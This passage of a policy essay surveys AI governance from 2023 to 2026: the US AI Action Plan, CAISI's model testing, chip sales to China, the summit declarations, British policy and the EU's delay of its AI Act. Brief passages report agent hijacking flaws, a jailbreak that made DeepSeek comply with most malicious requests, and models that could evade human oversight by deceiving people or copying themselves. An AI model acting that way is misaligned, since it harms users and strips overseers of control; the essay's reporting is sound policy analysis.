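The Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) contains more safety policy than its introduction suggests. Its signatories write that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that this makes the systems hard to use where lives are at stake. They propose a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces its answers), controlling AI systems, and making them harder to attack. They want the government to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They also propose a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and want agencies to plan their response to AI failures.

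The administration proposed stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders than Biden had required. Biden told agencies that fund biological research to make their grant recipients buy DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences, but a signed statement from the supplier was enough to show compliance. The Action Plan recommends enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and checks on customers. This is a precaution, because nobody has yet used AI to order and release a pathogen. In May 2025 Trump had ordered officials to revise the screening rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

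The Action Plan justifies testing frontier models by rivalry with other countries. It argues that adversaries will soon have the dangerous abilities found in today's American models, so the government should study them first. Accelerationists usually cite competition with China as a reason to drop safety measures, but the plan uses it to support one. Biden's order had listed models that escape human control through deception as a danger. The plan leaves this out of its list of threats from frontier models, although the research on control that it proposes would help with it.

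Safety advocates gave the Action Plan mixed reviews. Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute, welcomed the sections on interpretability and evaluation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said in ARI's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan would increase oversight while keeping "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations". That description is accurate, though the increase in oversight depends on companies agreeing to it. Carson objected to the proposal that agencies limit AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws. IAPP notes that the plan has no legal force. Trump signed three orders with it, on biased models, data centres and technology exports, and none concerns catastrophic risk.

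### What 10,000 comments asked for

In April 2025 the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 public comments it had received while drafting the Action Plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to sort them. About 93 per cent came from individuals, and about 95 per cent of those concerned copyright, often its effect on artists, according to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Most were short and hostile to AI. The institute also found 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them.

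| Topic | Recommendations from organisations |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, including energy and permits | 1,129 |
| Security | 721 |
| Talent and education | 662 |
| Evidence of risks | 605 |
| Government purchasing | 476 |
| Basic science | 462 |
| Export controls | 194 |
| Open-source AI | 156 |

About one recommendation in eight concerned evidence of AI's risks. These included compulsory testing by developers or outside auditors, incident reports, and full funding for the government's safety institute. Frontier developers tended to avoid the topic. Most recommendations on export controls were to make them stronger or more effective.

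Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted the same comments by outlook. They had Google's Gemini model give each one up to two of six labels, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate", and read 45 submissions closely themselves. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and the venture capital firms were classed as accelerationist. Andreessen Horowitz asked the government not to impose "onerous regulatory hoops based on speculative fear". Anthropic was nearly alone among companies in asking for compulsory national security tests. The labels are rough, since Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed on only about 85 per cent of them in a trial. The researchers also told Gemini to label any talk of a global AI race as "national security hawk", so one of the accelerationists' main arguments counted towards a different label.

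The administration's final choices followed the requests of organisations more than those of individuals. IAPP compared the Action Plan with 755 comments from organisations and found that it met common requests for data centres, energy, training and cooperation with industry. The plan left out copyright, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses, all of which many organisations had also raised. Copyright was the subject of most of the replies the White House received, and Trump said in his speech at the launch that enforcing it should not hold back innovation. People chose whether to comment, and artists had more reason to do so than satisfied users, so the replies do not measure public opinion as a poll would.

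### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology in November 2023. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Secretary of Commerce, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute had never had the power to impose standards, and had tested models only when companies agreed. Earlier that year, Wired reported that the institute had removed mentions of AI safety and fairness from its instructions to outside researchers and was asking them to reduce "ideological bias".

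CAISI continued to test AI systems. It found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The Action Plan had called for such studies, along with checks for Chinese propaganda.

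Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The number of companies with agreements rose from two to five under a president who had cancelled Biden's safety order. This is good evidence that accelerationist officials did not want to stop the government from examining models. They did remove its power to demand information, so CAISI's access now depends on the companies' willingness to cooperate.

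### Selling chips to China

Export policy is a test of the argument about China. If the race with China is the reason to spare American developers from regulation, the government should also want to slow their Chinese rivals, most directly by withholding advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The Action Plan calls denying adversaries computing power a matter of national security. It recommends tracking the location of chips and extending controls to the parts of chipmaking machines.

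In practice the administration loosened the controls on chips. In his last week in office, Biden had issued the "diffusion rule", which let eighteen close allies buy American AI chips freely, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept China, Russia and other adversaries shut out. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it would stifle innovation and insult dozens of friendly countries. The withdrawal is consistent with the race argument, since an Indian or Emirati company that cannot buy from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, may buy from China's Huawei instead. The main danger is that chips sold to third countries end up in China.

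Sales to China itself are harder to reconcile with the argument. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. The administration reversed that decision in July and in August agreed to take 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, roughly six times as powerful, in return for 25 per cent. The Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2026. The department reviews each application, and Nvidia can sell China at most half as many H200s as it sells to American customers.

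Sacks and Lutnick defended chip sales to China by arguing that a total ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, which would use the profits to improve its chips and compete with Nvidia everywhere. Chinese developers who build on American chips and software also find it hard to switch. Lutnick said in July that the United States was selling only its fourth-best chip, so American companies would stay ahead.

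This argument would be strong if Huawei could soon make enough good chips and Beijing were willing to depend on Nvidia, but neither seems likely. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded from Huawei's own plans that it would not match the H200 for about two years. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying even the H20, because they want a domestic industry whatever Washington sells. The H200 also weakened Lutnick's defence, since it was much closer than the H20 to Nvidia's best products. Chips are also scarce, so a chip sold to a Chinese laboratory may be one that an American start-up cannot buy.

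The strongest criticism came from the safety-centred side. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had asked for tighter controls in its public comment, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Advocates of safety rules have their own reason to want a longer American lead, because a country that is further ahead can spend more time on testing. Accelerationists who take the race seriously should want the same controls, and some Republican national security specialists did support them.

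Commercial and diplomatic interests explain the sales better than either theory does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person for access to a market he valued at $50 billion a year. Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of a trade deal in which China resumed sales of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. The H200 decision came six weeks after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a trade truce. The government also gained a share of the revenue.

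## International summits and British policy, 2023 to 2026

The remark about "incumbents" that Trump's advisers quoted in the AI Action Plan comes from a speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris in February 2025, at the third of four international summits on AI. Governments also met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in New Delhi in February 2026. None of the summits produced binding rules, but governments agreed on a written declaration at each one. By the Delhi summit, the warnings in the early declarations had almost disappeared.

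### What governments signed

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, called the first summit. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They were most worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, which an opponent of strict rules could accept. China signed, but its officials were absent on the second day, which Britain reserved for countries "with shared values", according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

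Ministers were more specific in Seoul. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024) includes a statement in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks. One was a model that gives terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and the other was a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish their own thresholds, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below them. MLex (2024) reported that Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the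 agreement.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), but the United States and Britain refused. The signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks "to information integrity", praised the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but they set no thresholds. Most of the text concerns access to AI, energy use, jobs and market concentration. It does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which a panel set up at Bletchley under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had published less than two weeks earlier.

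Both signed in Delhi, along with China and Russia. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund as endorsers. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk". On safety, the signatories agreed only that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important", and recognised "industry-led voluntary measures". An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026) described the declaration as cautious about surveillance and new pathogens, but neither word appears in the published text.

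| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | Paris, 2025 | Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest danger named | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Damage to the reliability of information | None |
| Main promise on safety | Joint research and policies based on risk | Work on thresholds for severe risk | Continued work on transparency | Recognition of voluntary measures |
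| Countries, besides the EU | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| China | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Signed |

American accelerationists did not cause the change in Paris. The hosts had widened the agenda before Vance spoke, and 58 countries signed the final statement against his advice. The number of signatories probably matters too, since ninety governments will sign a text only if it commits each of them to little.

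### Vance's case against regulation

Vance (2025) opened *Remarks* by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and the administration would make AI good for workers. His case against regulation is mostly the one Andreessen made in 2023, and the other three points have different origins.

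Vance promised an industrial revolution to match the steam engine or Bessemer steel, but thought it would "never come to pass" if regulation deterred people from taking risks. The history of steam only partly supports this growth argument. In the nineteenth century the United States Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers after explosions had killed many passengers, and steam power kept spreading. An accelerationist could fairly add that Congress acted only after the harm was plain. Safety advocates think it is unacceptable to wait that long when nobody would survive the harm.

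He then said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already led the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he argued, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. He promised a level playing field for everyone, including "big tech" and "little tech", the second a term Andreessen Horowitz had chosen for its political programme seven months before. Officials should ask that question, but the answer he implied did not fit the events of 2024, when most of the largest developers fought California's SB 1047. Musk supported the bill, but he was working for Trump by the time of these remarks.

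To show that light regulation works, Vance said the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion he expected the world to spend on AI in 2028. But America also has the largest cloud companies and the most venture capital, and Britain, which had no AI law either, attracted far less investment. His claim that the EU's privacy regulation burdened small firms with endless compliance costs was better supported. Research on websites after 2018 backs it, but only as an argument against rules that apply to firms of every size.

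He also predicted that nations would win the AI future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Techno-optimists often call for more energy, but a government can build power plants and also run safety tests, because the two do not compete for the same money or engineers.

### Trade, speech, workers and China in the same speech

Much of Vance's speech can be explained without techno-optimism. He complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said America would not accept it. His examples were the EU's privacy regulation and its Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle illegal and harmful content. Neither is an AI safety law, and governments of many ideologies defend their exporters. His promise that companies would build the most powerful systems in the United States, with chips designed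 and made there, is industrial policy, which Hayek would have opposed.

His remarks on free speech came from American conservative politics. He objected to European rules on misinformation and to image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man, and he promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias. Andreessen had similar complaints about censorship.

Vance said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who predicted otherwise were missing the point. Andreessen also expects AI to create jobs. But Vance tied his promise to a "worker-first approach to immigration", while the investors wanted more skilled immigrants. He also guaranteed workers a say in major policy decisions. He offered no evidence about jobs, and his comparison with the steam engine weakens his case, because machines of that era put many craftsmen out of work even as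 they raised wages in the long run.

Vance did not name China, but he warned against "authoritarian" regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology, and compared AI from such countries to their cameras and 5G equipment. He promised to stop adversaries from attaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people", implicitly conceding that some AI is dangerous enough to justify government action before anyone has used it. He saw the danger as depending on who holds the technology. The governments at Bletchley had also worried that developers might lose control of it. Vance gave no reason to think that unlikely, although he acknowledged near the end of his speech that safety concerns do not vanish.

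Supporters of Vance's Paris speech focused mostly on what it said about regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where Adam Thierer works, praised the speech as a rejection of the precautionary principle and a case for permissionless innovation. That describes perhaps half of the speech. *Which AI camp has Trump's ear now?* (2026), an opinion article in The Business Times, says the administration spent most of its first year treating talk of safety as code for censorship or as a competitor's trick. Vance had suggested both in Paris, but only the suspicion of competitors is a techno-optimist argument.

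### Macron's case for speed and the critics of Paris

President Emmanuel Macron of France also wanted speed. At the summit he announced more than €109 billion of investment commitments, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He promised to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and Macron contrasted Trump's "drill, baby, drill" with a French "plug, baby, plug", according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). In his closing address he called for less red tape, DW reported, but he differed from Vance, who had already left, in defending rules. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

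Macron argues that people will not use technology they do not trust, so sensible rules speed up its spread. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which seldom buy unchecked systems, but doubtful for consumers, hundreds of millions of whom took up chatbots before any European rules on general-purpose models applied. The EU later delayed parts of its AI Act, which suggests that European governments were not sure of the argument either.

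Safety researchers thought both men were talking about the wrong thing. Bengio complained that world leaders had missed a chance to take the evidence of major risks seriously, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a missed opportunity. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, ethicists at Oxford, used the same phrase in *The Paris AI Summit* for different reasons, and they welcomed the move away from Bletchley's language of existential threats. Supporters of more regulation were as divided in 2025 as they had been over the pause letter two years before.

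### Why Washington signed in Delhi

The American government never officially explained its refusal to sign in Paris, as the Law Gazette noted. The best clue is the difference between the Paris and Delhi texts. The Paris signatories backed a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, promised AI that was "sustainable for people and the planet", and mentioned gender equality. The Trump administration opposed nearly all of this in other settings. The Delhi text omits the UN dialogue, the panel and gender equality, and adds a phrase about "respecting national sovereignty".

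American officials had not softened their position by the Delhi summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) credited Vance with trying to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" and told delegates that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings points out that in the same speech he called regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity", with Congress writing the American one. His objection in Delhi was therefore about who makes the rules, so it concerned sovereignty more than speed.

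India and the United States both had commercial reasons to agree. India expected more than $200 billion of investment over two years, American technology companies announced new projects there during the summit, and the two countries signed a separate declaration friendly to entrepreneurs. Fortune (2026) reported that many participants had hoped instead for a way for middle powers to stop a few American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits.

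Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told AFP that the American signature proved the agenda was "AI-industry approved". But China, Cuba and Iran also signed, and the more likely explanation is that signing required no country to give anything up. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, thought it important that there were any commitments at all, and wanted governments to turn them into binding law.

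### Britain tests models but does not legislate

Britain's position in 2023 combined techno-optimism with precaution. A week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and then published an official assessment of AI's dangers, including loss of control. He did not think companies should judge the safety of their own models, but his answer was "not to rush to regulate". Instead, he founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced that companies would work with governments on tests before release. This was mild precaution, like Biden's order, but weaker because companies had no legal duty to hand over anything.

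Labour's 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, and the party won the election that July. No bill had followed by December 2025, when *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a Labour contributor, blamed "competing priorities" and asked for a law against building superintelligence.

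Growth was a competing priority. On 13 January 2025 the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit. The plan's 50 recommendations included a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing power by 2030, continued support for the AI Safety Institute, and "AI Growth Zones", where data centres would get faster planning permission and better access to electricity. The government cited an estimate, based on work by the International Monetary Fund, that full use of AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to Britain.

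Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration on 11 February, the day of Vance's speech. Three days later Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

### Washington or growth

Downing Street denied following the Americans. A spokesperson told the BBC that the decision was "about our own national interest". Officially, Britain refused because the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. If that was the real reason, Britain found the text too weak, while Vance's speech suggests that Washington found it too strong. The institute's new name fits the stated concern with security, and it came four months before the Trump administration renamed the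 American institute.

Others doubted the official reason at the time. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal as a way of staying close to American partners. The official reason became harder to believe when Britain signed the Delhi text after the Americans had. That text has less on global governance than the Paris text and only a vague sentence about security.

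The evidence is even stronger for the delayed AI bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The two motives are hard to separate because most of the companies ministers hoped to attract were American. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal worth billions of pounds. In *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers Conference*, Lammy (2025) cited the deal as proof of Britain's ambition.

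The pursuit of growth nevertheless explains the general direction of policy better. Starmer adopted Clifford's plan a week before Trump took office, and Sunak had declined to legislate while Biden was still president. Ministers' arguments for speed also sound more like worry about a stagnant economy than like e/acc. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told OpenAI's conference that governments that seize AI faster will surge ahead and those that hesitate will fall behind, but he was mainly talking about hospital queues and bloated public services. Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025*, compared AI to the Cold War race for microchips, in which Soviet planners copied an American chip and lost to American entrepreneurs. He argued that Britain "must think like the US, not act like the USSR".

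Kyle's story contains some of Hayek's argument against planning. But he also insisted that a government can shape how AI unfolds, and the Action Plan put the state in charge of a good deal of investment. His certainty that AI "is going to happen" is not a sign of accelerationist influence either. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research from 2022, before ChatGPT, that found the same sense of inevitability in the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany.

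### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

British ministers changed their tone in late 2026. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The institute's staff wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

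10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails":

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of criminals.

Burnham wants the G20 to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the latest budget added £500 million to test frontier models and defend against cyberattacks.

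A cyberattack the previous week helps to explain the timing. It had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the six months before. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of the figures and that investigators had not established who was responsible. The attack is a reason for better defences, which the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require of essential services, but the institute's letter is better evidence about self-improving AI.

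Burnham's proposals are less specific than the plan ministers agreed in Seoul two and a half years earlier to set thresholds for models that evade human oversight. He has not revived the 2024 manifesto promise. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. Until then, companies' cooperation with the institute will be voluntary, as it was under Sunak. A techno-optimist could accept much of this, since it puts little burden on developers and lets them keep building.

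Burnham is not following Washington on international rules. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. But the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham needs both the American and Chinese governments to agree. Both signed Sunak's Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophe but imposed no duties. A compact with compulsory incident reports and outside inspection would require much more of them, and the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

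## The European Union's delay of its AI Act

Unlike Britain, the European Union passed binding rules for AI, but it later postponed a large part of them. The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages until August 2027. In July 2026, the EU delayed most of the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months, less than a week before they were due to begin. Nobody in Brussels held a post like David Sacks's. Ursula von der Leyen, the German conservative who leads the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed both the Act, in 2021, and the delay.

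### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the law's four levels of risk. The highest level covers banned practices, such as social scoring and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in products such as surgical robots. Before selling one, a company must assess its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make sure people can oversee it. Companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and the Act adds no duties for most other AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate rules since August 2025. Their developers must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained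 with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The AI Act is more precautionary than anything in Biden's order, because a company must show that a high-risk system complies before selling it. It is still less strict than the World Charter for Nature, because most companies certify their own systems and have to show only that they took the required steps, not that the system is harmless.

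### Mistral and the revolt of November 2023

The Commission wrote its first draft before ChatGPT existed and said almost nothing about what were then called foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The European Parliament added requirements for them in June 2023. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, replied in an open letter that the amended draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

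That autumn, the governments of Germany, France and Italy, the three largest member states, took up the complaint. At a technical committee meeting on 9 November, they turned against any rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss, according to Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm. Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in place of untested norms, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Euractiv (2023) added that they wanted no penalties at first. The governments argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Under their proposal, the law would have covered ChatGPT but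 not GPT-4, the model that powered it. Andreessen Horowitz made nearly the same distinction in opposing California's SB 1047 the following summer.

Two young companies had a lot to gain. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg firm with money from SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, President Macron's digital minister until 2022, led the lobbying for Mistral, a Paris start-up a few months old. Fortune (2023) described him as a co-founder of the company. American technology companies had been trying to weaken the Act since its first draft, TIME reported, but they had not turned three governments against part of it.

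A writer for Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, called the proposal "regulation-washing" because nobody outside the companies would check whether they kept their promises. AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern on 28 November. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful, but let developers show compliance by following a code of practice. They also excused open-weight models below the systemic-risk level from much of the paperwork. Within days, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer invented.

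Three days after the settlement, Mistral announced that it had raised about €385 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2024 Microsoft invested €15 million and began distributing Mistral's models. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because ministers had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to American technology companies. The investments came after the negotiations, so they are not evidence that Andreessen Horowitz shaped the French position. Macron had his own reason to protect Mistral, which was the only French company with a chance of competing with OpenAI.

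### Draghi's figures

In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that von der Leyen had requested. By his figures, the gap between American and EU output had widened from about 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023 at constant prices, or from 4 to 12 per cent after adjusting for price differences between the two economies. Lower productivity explained about 70 per cent of the difference in output per person. Most of the productivity gap came from digital technology. Outside the main technology industries, Europe's productivity had roughly kept pace with US productivity between 2000 and 2019. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and American companies and institutions had developed about 70 per cent of the leading AI models since 2017.

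Draghi also expected the EU's workforce to shrink by almost two million people a year by 2040, so growth would have to come from productivity. Andreessen makes the same argument about rich countries with falling populations. But Draghi's main remedy was €750 to €800 billion of extra investment a year, or 4.4 to 4.7 per cent of EU output, partly funded by joint public borrowing. That is closer to industrial policy than to the free market Andreessen's manifesto supports.

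He named regulation as one of several causes. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and criticised the AI Act's extra duties for models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. He also blamed expensive electricity, scarce venture capital and a single market still divided by national rules. The AI Act had been in force for only five weeks when he published, so it could not have caused a gap that had been growing for two decades. His figures are good evidence that Europe needs more technology, but they do little to show that loosening the Act would provide it.

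A year later, in a September 2025 speech, Draghi went further and asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks". His request applied the precautionary principle to regulation. It has the same weakness as the strong form of that principle applied to AI, because the EU could learn about many of the drawbacks only by putting the rules into force.

### The Digital Omnibus

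Companies had asked for a pause before Draghi did. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. Their campaign group, the EU AI Champions Initiative, had started at the Paris summit, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause.

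On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several laws at once. Member states and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after missing an April target because they disagreed about which products the Act should cover, according to Mondaq. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

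| | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal, 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | 6 months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | From 2 August 2027 | 12 months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
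| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, with no set level |
| Registering systems that their makers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Required | Not required | Required, with a shorter form |
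| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025 | Same duties | Same duties |

Legislators accepted the Commission's latest dates but reversed some of its other changes. They also softened the Act in ways the Commission had not proposed. They exempted machinery from most of the Act and told the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. However, they strengthened enforcement by giving the Commission's AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies, including over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

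The effects of the delay can last longer than sixteen months because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling it to private employers indefinitely without meeting the high-risk duties, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption was in the original Act, but the later date lets many more systems qualify. The exemption probably matters less for software that companies update constantly than for products that stay the same for years.

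### Missing standards

The best reason for waiting was that companies could not yet know what compliance meant. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the EU relies on technical standards to define that level. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply. The Commission had wanted them by spring 2025, but the European standards bodies were late, and many governments had not chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered the August 2026 deadline practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most*.

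Accelerationists could fairly cite the delay as a case of officials making rules before they had the knowledge to write them. But company employees and consultants, not officials, held more than half the seats on the committee drafting the late standards, according to a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Missing standards justify waiting until they exist, as the Commission first proposed. Legislators preferred fixed dates because companies can plan for them, though the standards could be late again.

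Compliance costs were a weaker reason for the delay. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping the duty to train staff, but the final law partly kept that duty. The delay itself accounted for between €68 million and €204 million. Even the full €429.5 million is less than a thousandth of the annual investment that Draghi thought Europe needed.

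### Objections to the delay

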